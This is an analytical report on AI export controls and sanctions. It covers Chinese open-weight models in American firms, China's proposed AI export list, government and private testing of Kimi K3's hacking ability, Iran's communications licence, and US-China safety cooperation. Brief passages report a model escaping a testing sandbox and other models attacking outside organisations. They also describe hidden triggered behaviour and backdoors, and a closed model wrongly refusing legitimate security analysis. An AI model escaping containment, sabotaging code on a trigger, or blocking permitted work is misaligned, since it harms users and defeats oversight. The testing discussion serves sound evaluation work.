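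The seller also still has a conflict of interest, because a developer that earns money from a customer may hesitate to report it. Goodman and colleagues proposed an international commission for a shared computer centre in Russia, with researchers and monitors from both countries as well as the manufacturer. A smaller commission of this kind could examine disputed API logs. Chinese companies would probably bargain for lighter supervision than the Soviet Union accepted, because they can already use capable Chinese models.

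The terms would also have to keep up with the technology. The Cyber 172 reached China more than four years after Control Data applied for its licence, and an AI model that old would be of little use. A fixed limit on capability would also become outdated. A regular review could instead end the special supervision once the model offers no dangerous ability that downloadable models lack. The November 2026 rule on rented chips has a fixed limit, equivalent to about 750 H100s. If chips became ten times as fast, 75 would reach that limit, so an ordinary business could eventually need a licence meant for the developer of a frontier model.

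## Downloadable models used across the border

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later cut off a user, whereas the manufacturer of a supercomputer in Moscow could withhold spare parts and a developer that sells API access can close an account. The publisher of the weights also has no customer list or logs, and it cannot recall the copies if it later discovers a danger.

The developer therefore controls, in practice, only one of the five terms of a bounded arrangement, the version it publishes. It can name permitted users and purposes in a licence, and Moonshot attached a custom licence to Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. But the developer usually has to rely on someone else to report a breach.

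In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). If the hackers ran the model on their own machines, DeepSeek could not have stopped them by closing an account.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

The best-known Chinese military use of an American open-weight model is ChatBIT, from 2024. Reuters reported that November on a paper about it by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers built ChatBIT by further training an early version of Meta's Llama, with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They meant it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

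Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised but could do little else. American export law did not cover published weights, and even the January 2025 rule exempted them. Within days of the report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

The paper showed that military researchers had experimented with Llama, but not that the army had put ChatBIT into service. ChatBIT's training set was also very small by the field's standards. Chinese developers have since published much stronger models of their own, so the Chinese army has less reason to want an American one.

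### Chinese models in American companies

By 2026 politicians in Washington were more worried about Americans using Chinese models than about the reverse. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House committee on China, after a seven-month investigation. It found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used in the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative to match them on price and performance.

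The investigators questioned three companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one of Moonshot's. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

The number of other companies that do the same is uncertain, and the committee concluded that much of the use is hard to track. Alibaba's Qwen models rank among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, but downloads are a poor measure of use. A cloud company may download a model once and serve ten thousand customers with it, while a programmer's automated test may download the same file every night. A company that builds a product on a Chinese model also doesn't have to tell its customers that it did so.

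Some users want an open-weight model for reasons other than price. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion. The model refused because its safeguards misclassified the questions as hacking. Hugging Face then analysed the attack with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

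### What Washington has restricted

So far the American government has mostly restricted its own purchases. In June the Pentagon extended its list of Chinese military companies to 188 names, including Alibaba and Baidu, and barred them from defence contracts starting 30 June. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). A ban on direct contracts probably would not by itself stop a defence supplier from downloading Alibaba's Qwen models, because the supplier would not be buying anything from Alibaba.

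The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with DeepSeek, ordering federal civilian agencies to remove it from their systems. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, see the order as a sign that the government is relying more on its supply-chain security powers. Experts expected the ban to influence private companies too, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). A software firm with both government and private customers, for example, may find it simpler to remove DeepSeek from its product than to maintain two versions.

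Officials have considered much broader measures. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that in 2025 the White House weighed an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered using supply-chain restrictions and the Entity List, and two security offices considered issuing an official warning against Chinese models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials accused the company of distillation and suggested using emergency economic powers.

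Axios expects an Entity List designation to cut off American access to a developer's models. That is doubtful for open weights, because downloading a public file supplies the developer with nothing. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model, when Zhipu had been on the list for 18 months. A designation might still deter corporate lawyers, and it would complicate any direct deal between an American cloud company and the developer.

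The White House's AI framework of August 2026 lets companies voluntarily submit closed models to the government for review before release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, but according to Axios it expressly does not restrict open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on the developer's cooperation. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration feared an oligopoly of closed American models more than it feared Chinese competition.

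The industry had lobbied for this outcome. According to Just Security, 179 AI companies asked officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. All four sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over its open-weight models. The 12 recommendations in the House's November report include banning all Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The two chairmen compared the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 and which later cost billions to remove.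 The recommendations are not binding, and a private American company that sells nothing to the government can still download Qwen and build on it.

### What Beijing wants to keep at home

The Chinese government could cut off American companies' access to new Chinese models. In July officials discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Nine days after that report, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against treating that remark alone as China's policy, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

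On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3's published weights should therefore stay outside the controls, even if its successors are restricted.

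The draft would ban the export of six of the 23 technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The banned group includes AI that writes and alters malicious code, and models trained on "core data", a legal class of highly sensitive information. The restricted group includes the weights, source code and design of any large model that meets one of three tests:

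- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights, or parameters;
- it ranks among the world's best by the draft's standards, which The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* describes as a top-ten place in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency.

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 32,000 H100 chips would need about three months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Kimi K3 passes the size test with 2.8 trillion parameters. Alibaba has announced models of 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so the limit will cover more flagship models each year. The ranking test is vaguer because the draft does not specify which rankings count.

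Developers could still publicly release the weights of a model on the restricted list. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces answers in which the Commerce Ministry's spokesman promised automatic licences for open-source releases, so a developer could in most cases export as soon as it filed. API access would stay outside the controls. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, which could be automatic if the developer owned the servers.

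The proposal therefore gives Beijing a way to stop open releases in future but does not stop them now. Thorbecke interprets it the same way in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. The rules for the banned group are stricter because Chinese law grants licences only for restricted technology. A model that officials judged to be a tool for writing malicious code could therefore probably not be released at all.

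Since 16 October companies have had to register before they license any of the listed technologies to users abroad or transfer ownership to them. The notice requires details of the recipient, the destination and the intended use, but an open release has no particular recipient or destination. Companies can evidently register open releases anyway. A social media account of the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system works, but the releases are easy to check.

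Some developers have become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Zhipu reviewed the model for security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Ding and Anderson link these steps to the government's signals about risk. Alibaba also has a commercial reason, since it can charge for a model that customers cannot download.

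A source told Reuters that China was likely to adopt the rules by the end of the year, according to The Standard. Researchers at Chinese developers were still asking whether they could train or run their best models in foreign-owned data centres abroad. Moonshot and Alibaba depend on these data centres more than their competitors do, the analyst Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). They might need an American licence for the chips and a Chinese one for the model that runs on them.

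### Testing a rival's model without its help

Open weights also help people who study a model's dangers. Anyone can test the model, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and publish the results without the developer's consent. Testing a closed model requires at least an account, which the developer can cancel.

British and US government testers assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot released the model online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment mentions no help from Moonshot. The model's hosting set-up limited the testers to a selection of their usual tests.

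The first test, ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At the last stage, the attacker can run any code on the target computer. The American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

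The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave the model a way into the network and let it work without help.

| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 28.5 | up to 7 in 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not stated |

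UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it initial access. But it succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might stop an attack that worked in the test.

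The scores understate the danger from Kimi K3 in another respect. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A criminal using the public versions may therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

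Tests like these also show how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. UK AISI, which had earlier tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. If that gap holds, Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to selected defenders gives them only a few months' head start.

Private companies can do the same work. Frontier Security, an American firm, found that Kimi K3 could escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) built by the British institute. According to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, the model did not then attack anyone else's website. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also escaped from tests that summer, and some had attacked outside organisations. The developers disclosed those escapes themselves,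 whereas a firm with no connection to Moonshot reported the problem with Kimi K3.

A tester who has a model's weights still lacks its training data and any internal versions. The House committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. For instance, a model could write sound code in every test and insert a flaw only when a request mentions a particular company. Testing a few thousand requests would not rule this out.

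### Certification before hosting

Just Security proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, American or foreign, to pass safety tests before it enters the American market. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. An industry body under government supervision could run them, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested, or auditors approved by CAISI could, as a bill in Congress proposes. If later testing found a flaw, the model would lose market access.

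For open-weight models, the easiest place to apply such a rule is the platform that hosts them. An auditor would test a specific file and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. A cloud company such as Amazon, which already offers Zhipu's models, would check the fingerprint before offering the model to customers. If an Ohio company used the certified model there, Amazon could identify it and log its requests or cut off its access, restoring some of the supervision the developer gave up by releasing the weights.

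Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, so a certificate that depended on them would mean little. The auditor should test the model as an attacker would use it, after removing the refusals and retraining it for the harmful task. UK AISI and CAISI already do part of this when they switch off the safeguards on American models. A model that was too dangerous in that condition would fail, even if the original version refused harmful requests. Tencent's approach of reducing the harmful ability itself should last longer than refusals, but further training may restore some of that ability, so the auditor would have to try that too.

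People constantly retrain popular models, and each new version has a new fingerprint. Testing every version would be impossible. The rule could exempt versions of a certified model unless someone had retrained them for hacking or biology, since the auditor would already have measured what the original can do after retraining.

The charge of protectionism is harder to answer. Just Security argues that treating Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as safe would use safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism", and suggests that Anthropic may want something similar. Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open weights and supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. But it also supports measures against distillation by companies based in authoritarian states, and these would affect its Chinese competitors.

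Even an honest test could affect Chinese developers more than American ones. The leading American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but they run on their developers' servers behind safeguards that users cannot remove, so they could pass a test that Kimi K3 failed. Chan pointed out to Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. The difference in treatment would be justified if it resulted from how developers release their models, but then an American open-weight model with the same abilities would have to fail too. Publishing the thresholds in advance and letting developers appeal to a second auditor would make a biased decision easier to spot. Just Security would eventually prefer a neutral international agency, which China could help design.

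An American auditor can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it even if the developer refuses to submit it. Beijing would have trouble objecting in principle, since it screens public chatbots itself, although largely for political content.

Copies that people have already downloaded would escape the rule. The largest models are still hard to run in private, however. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 trillion bytes, and an H100 chip holds 80 billion, so a user needs 35 chips just to load it. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would still require 18. Most companies would rent that equipment from a host, which would have to check the certificate. A foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could buy its own chips or find a host abroad. Smaller models can run on a single computer, without a host.

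Certification would therefore be much better at regulating ordinary American business use than at stopping a determined attacker. Testing models before their weights are released would help more. Moonshot waited eleven days between launching its model online and releasing the weights, which gave the two institutes time for a preliminary look. But a developer in Beijing decides for itself whether to leave such a gap, and an American rule could only make American platforms wait before offering the model.

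## Consumer software exempted from American sanctions on Iran

American sanctions forbid most trade with Iran, but since 2010 the Treasury has let companies provide Iranians with services and software for communicating over the internet. The United States has tried to open ordinary software to Iran's people while keeping most of it from their government. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make that distinction, because it cannot choose who downloads them.

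The Treasury exempts consumer software through a general licence, a standing permission for a class of transactions. A company that meets the conditions can go ahead without applying. For a transaction outside the class, it has to apply for a specific licence, which is similar to Commerce's approval of institutions by name for Mythos 5.

The Iran sanctions cover services as well as goods, so an American company needs a legal basis for serving someone in Tehran even if the software stays on its own servers. The dispute over whether using a model counts as an export therefore matters much less for Iran than for China.

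### From free email to cloud services

The first version of the permission, in March 2010, covered only services and software for personal communication that were free to the public, according to *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). General License D added paid versions and some equipment in May 2013.

General License D-1 replaced General License D in February 2014. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Publication of Iran General License D-1* (2014), lists instant messaging, chat, email, social networking, photo and film sharing, web browsing and blogging. An annex adds phones, laptops, home satellite terminals, anti-virus programs and tools for getting around censorship.

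In September 2022 Iranians were protesting over the death of Mahsa Amini in the custody of the morality police. The Iranian government was cutting off the internet to hide its violent response, according to OFAC, as reported in a client note by the law firm Willkie (2022). OFAC widened the permission on 23 September with *General License D-2*, and in May 2024 it moved the terms into the permanent regulations as section 560.540.

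| | D-1 (2014) | D-2 (2022) | Section 560.540 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication covered | Personal | Any | Any |
| Software must be | Necessary for it | Incidental to it, or enable services that are | As in D-2 |
| Services named | Messaging, email, social networking and similar | Also video calls, online learning, games, maps and automated translation | As in D-2 |
| Cloud services | Not mentioned | Covered if they support a permitted activity | As in D-2 |
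| Laptops | No separate speed limit | No separate speed limit | Limited from June 2024 |

A tailor in Isfahan might use the same messaging app to talk to her sister and her customers. Under D-1, an American provider had reason to worry about whether the messages to customers counted as "personal". OFAC removed that word so that companies would not have to check, according to Global Compliance News' *United States OFAC issues updated Iran general license related to certain services* (2022).

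The 2024 limit on laptops is one weighted teraflop, or roughly a trillion high-precision calculations a second, adjusted for the type of processor. OFAC was concerned that somebody could connect many fast laptops to make a powerful computer. The limit applies to equipment sent to Iran, not to American servers that Iranians reach over the internet, so it would not restrict a hosted AI model.

### What counts as communication

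OFAC's list of services is illustrative, so a service not on it may still qualify. In its published answers to exporters, OFAC (2024) accepts office software, desktop publishing programs, and educational software that students use to watch lectures, take tests and receive grades. It rejects enterprise management software, such as payroll systems. If a company sells several programs as a package, every program in it must qualify.

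Cloud companies often do not know who uses their customers' services. Suppose a Dutch company runs a messaging application on rented American servers, and some of its users live in Iran. The American cloud company must check, using information it has in the ordinary course of business, that the Dutch company is not under sanctions and provides a qualifying service. OFAC does not generally expect the cloud company to investigate the application's users in Iran. If the Dutch company sold payroll software in Iran instead, the cloud company would have to work out whether its own support was a prohibited export.

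The permission does not cover people or companies whose property the Treasury has blocked, or web hosting for commercial entities in Iran. So the tailor can email her customers through an American service, but her shop cannot rent American hosting for its website under this rule. A company also may not provide a service if it knows, or has reason to know, that the service is for the Iranian government.

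The ban on serving the government has one large exception, which lets an Iranian ministry use qualifying services and software that are free and widely available to the public. OFAC does not explain the exception in the regulations, but a free email provider would struggle to identify every civil servant among its users. The ban is therefore strictest for paid services, where the provider at least has a paying customer to check.

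### Whether the permission covers chatbots

OFAC's answers of May 2024 do not mention AI chatbots, although ChatGPT had been public for 18 months by then. In November 2026, the Iranian news agency Mehr reviewed the rules in *کدام خدمات هوش مصنوعی برای ایرانیها محدود شد؛ معرفی جایگزینها* (2026). It concluded that the general licence does not automatically cover every AI service, and that a company's refusal to serve Iran does not prove that the law forbids doing so.

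A developer could reasonably argue that some uses of a chatbot are exempt. The regulations name automated translation and online learning, and many people use chatbots for both. OFAC accepts office software because it helps people communicate, and a chatbot that drafts letters serves a similar purpose. If the Dutch messaging company used an American model only to translate its users' messages, the developer could argue fairly strongly that it was supporting a permitted service.

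The case is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. "Chat" in the regulations probably means conversation between people. A model that helps the tailor write to a customer can also calculate her employees' wages, as the payroll software does. OFAC wrote the rule on packages for separate programs, and it is unclear how the rule would apply to a single model with many uses. A cautious lawyer would ask the Treasury for guidance first.

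A developer also could not rely on the permission if Commerce required a licence under its rules on dangerous users and uses. These include the rule on military-intelligence users that Commerce cited in its June order to Anthropic, so a similar order would override the Iran permission for the model it named.

### Why companies stay away

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave Iran off their lists of supported countries, according to Mehr. In October 2026, Iranians who opened the ChatGPT application began to see a message that their country was not supported. Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), citing the Iranian agency Fars, reports that the restriction predated the message, but that Iran's communications ministry had bypassed it at the network level, so people could use the application normally until the method stopped working.

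Iranian users of Claude had similar trouble in July, when Anthropic began checking accounts it suspected of fraud. Several wrote on X that they had lost their accounts, and one said he had also lost his $100 subscription payment. ILNA's *تعلیق حساب ایرانیها در هوش مصنوعی Claude شروع شد* adds that Anthropic apparently does not accept Iranian identity documents, so these users could not easily appeal. The reports are based on users' own posts, and proxy use may have triggered some of the suspensions.

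Mehr attributes the companies' absence partly to caution about sanctions. That is plausible, because a company must decide for itself whether its service qualifies and is liable if the Treasury disagrees. In September 2026 an individual agreed to pay $1,427,230 over dealings with Iran that included consulting for an Iranian software company, according to OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). That work was quite different from running a chatbot, but at an assumed $20 a month, a developer would need almost 6,000 Iranian subscribers for a year to take in that much.

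Collecting payment is also hard. American banks may process payments for permitted services, but they may not debit or credit an Iranian account. An Iranian subscriber would have to pay through a third country, and OpenAI does not accept payment methods from countries outside its list. A free service avoids this problem, but the developer then bears the computing costs and legal risk without earning subscription income. Developers do not have to disclose these reasons, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. OpenAI also excludes mainland China, where no comparable trade ban applies, so sanctions are probably not its only consideration.

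Behzad Akbari, Iran's deputy communications minister, claims that the United States has blocked Iranians from about 30 per cent of the internet's main sites and services. His examples include AI models and tools for education and programming, according to Gooya News. He attributes all of this to American sanctions, although American law allows companies to offer some of these services to Iranians and the companies have chosen not to.

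Gooya News also reports that Iranians had recently lost access to the certificates that secure websites, which disrupted banking. The American permission expressly covers software for issuing and checking such certificates. But it does not cover blocked institutions, which may include the affected banks, so the providers may have cut off access because the law required it or because they were too cautious.

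### Iran's own blocking

The Iranian government has blocked far more of its people's online access than cautious American companies have. For years it filtered sites such as YouTube and Instagram, and people bypassed the filters with cheap virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country. In January 2026 the government cut off the internet during mass protests. It imposed a complete block on 28 February, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, according to América TeVé's *El apagón de internet en Irán, que dura meses, hunde negocios* (2026).

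Most of the country's 90 million people could reach only a domestic network of state-approved content. In March, cash.ch's *Iran bleibt im Internet-Blackout* reported that a small part of the military and political elite still had unrestricted access. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated that the blackout directly cost the economy $30 million to $40 million a day. The October complaints about ChatGPT suggest that at least some people were back online by then.

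The American licence protects sellers of VPN software and home satellite terminals from Treasury penalties, but their Iranian customers can still be arrested. Iran banned the American satellite service Starlink in 2025, and its state media regularly report arrests for using Starlink or illegal VPNs.

### A general licence for AI models

The United States could issue a similar permission for people in China. It might cover free chat applications and models below a stated level of ability, and exclude the army, the police and companies on American blacklists. The developer would act on what it already knew about its users, as the cloud company does with the Dutch messaging service, so officials would not have to vet millions of people.

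Such a permission would be less necessary for China than for Iran, because American export law probably already lets a developer serve an ordinary Chinese user. Its main value would be that developers would know Commerce had approved this kind of use in advance, and would have less reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

A permission still would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to drop their own bans on China. The Iranian experience suggests that its wording would affect how willing companies are to offer their services. Naming chatbots and excusing honest mistakes about a user's identity would remove some legal doubt, but would not address Anthropic's concern about legal compulsion in China.

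A general-purpose model poses a harder problem because it does more than carry messages. Police officers can discuss a dissident on a messaging application, but they can also use an AI model to search thousands of her friends' messages for evidence against her. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted Iranian attempts to use Claude to spread state propaganda and to spy on dissidents and ethnic minorities, Bezhan reports in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*. These users had evidently gained access even though Iran was not on the list of supported countries.

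If the Treasury simply added chatbots to the Iranian list, the exception for free public services would let an Iranian ministry use them too. That is tolerable for email, but much less so for a model that can analyse surveillance records. A permission for AI would have to forbid such uses by anyone, and the developer would have to monitor its traffic for them. Developers might be reluctant, because a company that reads its users' requests is more likely to have "reason to know" that a user works for the state. The rule could encourage monitoring by protecting developers that promptly close a state user's account.

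Governments can also withdraw a general licence from everyone at once. On 24 August 2026 the Treasury suspended five other Iranian general licences, including those for academic exchanges and personal remittances, and gave users until 8 September to wind down, according to OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026). It suspended several aviation licences in September, according to Legal 500's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026). Neither group included the permission for communications. But one of the licences suspended in August had allowed American universities to teach online courses to students in Iran, so they lost permission to teach the courses even though the video software for them was still permitted.

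On 10 September OFAC also began refusing specific licences for Iran by default, with exceptions for cases such as risks to life. A developer unsure whether its chatbot qualifies can still apply for a specific licence, but will probably be refused.

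## Which safety research rivals could do together

Academic exchanges with Iran lost their general licence in August 2026, but Americans usually need no licence for publishable AI safety research with colleagues in China. A legal project can still help a rival build a stronger model, so researchers and the governments that fund them need to choose topics carefully.

### What American and Chinese researchers already do

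American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and has stayed ahead since. Their chart, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most safety research still comes from Americans without foreign co-authors.

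More recent figures suggest the ties are weakening. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of machine-learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to a decline in joint American-Chinese work. In the neighbouring field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 13 American-Chinese papers and 29 American-British ones. Chinese authors make up a smaller share of safety research than of AI research in general, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, although that count covers only papers with an English title or abstract.

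The United States and China have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. When they renewed it for five years in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The agreement therefore offers no official programme for joint work on AI safety.

Government testing bodies cooperate without China. Bucknall and colleagues describe a trial in which an international network of AI safety institutes tested models with software built by two of its members. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese institutions had launched a counterpart in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built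 Their Own AI Safety*, call the launch a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China.

Senior scientists from China and the West also meet without their governments through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. In Beijing they proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice they called for research on independent ways to verify developers' safety claims. Developers don't have to follow the statements these meetings produce.

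The best-documented joint work of 2026 also consists of agreed texts. In February more than 100 experts published *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated its advisory panel. In March researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI.

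In May more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. The result was *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann among its lead writers. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all writing in a personal capacity. They added a fourth heading, society's resilience to AI accidents and misuse, to the three in the 2025 version, because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough. They also asked for better safeguards on open-weight models, and for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

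An agenda of this kind sets out what funders should support, but not which of the projects a university in California could safely run with one in Shanghai.

### Four risks in four areas

In an April 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues examine which safety research rivals could do together. The 22 researchers, mostly from British and American institutions, identify four ways such joint research could go wrong.

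Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways, because techniques that make a model safer sometimes also improve its performance. It could help the rival more than it helps the country that is ahead. It could also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, two countries studying how AI might attack a power grid may have to describe their own grids. And a partner could use the project to cause harm, perhaps by planting a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in software that both sides will use.

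The paper then applies the four risks to four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its equipment, such as how many chips a data centre holds. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and research software. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

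| | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and does not improve the system | Minimal: partners can limit the checks to properties they all know already | Minimal to moderate: work on hardware may reveal how chips are built, though some methods avoid this | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor to fake compliance, but outsiders can inspect open code |
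| Protocols | Minimal: partners write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what they all know | Minimal: partners can leave out security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though countries may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can also speed up other AI research | Minimal to moderate: the rival may use the tools too, but shared use makes this easier to notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe the national systems they build on | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or tamper with them |
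| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: testers find ways to get more out of a model | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: tests for weapons or hacking require specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: a partner could misuse access to a model in a joint test, but probably not unnoticed |

Verification rates well in the table because it checks a specific claim. If a developer states that it trained a model on a certain set of documents, a checker only has to confirm or refute that. A tester who tries to find out what the model learned from may discover things the developer never meant to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

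Protocols are even better suited to joint work, since the partners only have to write down what they already know. The main danger is that a government may push for standards that favour its own companies, and the science may suffer.

Evaluations carry more risk because the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability can also improve products. For example, researchers found that models solved many problems better when told to "think step by step". Testers used the instruction to measure what models could do, and developers then built it into their products. If an American institute shared a similar unpublished trick, a Chinese developer could use it immediately.

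The ratings are structured expert judgement. The researchers assessed each combination using published work and historical examples, but did not measure how much any joint project had leaked or helped a rival. They do not claim that their four risks are the only ones. None of them lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so the table may be less reliable on what Beijing would consider sensitive.

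The ratings also favor some areas over others. Verification and protocols get low ratings partly because partners can avoid the sensitive topics, but partners can do that in evaluations too. For example, two universities could test whether models give biased answers in Mandarin and English without discussing weapons. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this in their text, but their table doesn't reflect it. If it did, such tests would probably rank close to protocols. The choice of project within an area therefore matters at least as much as the choice of area.

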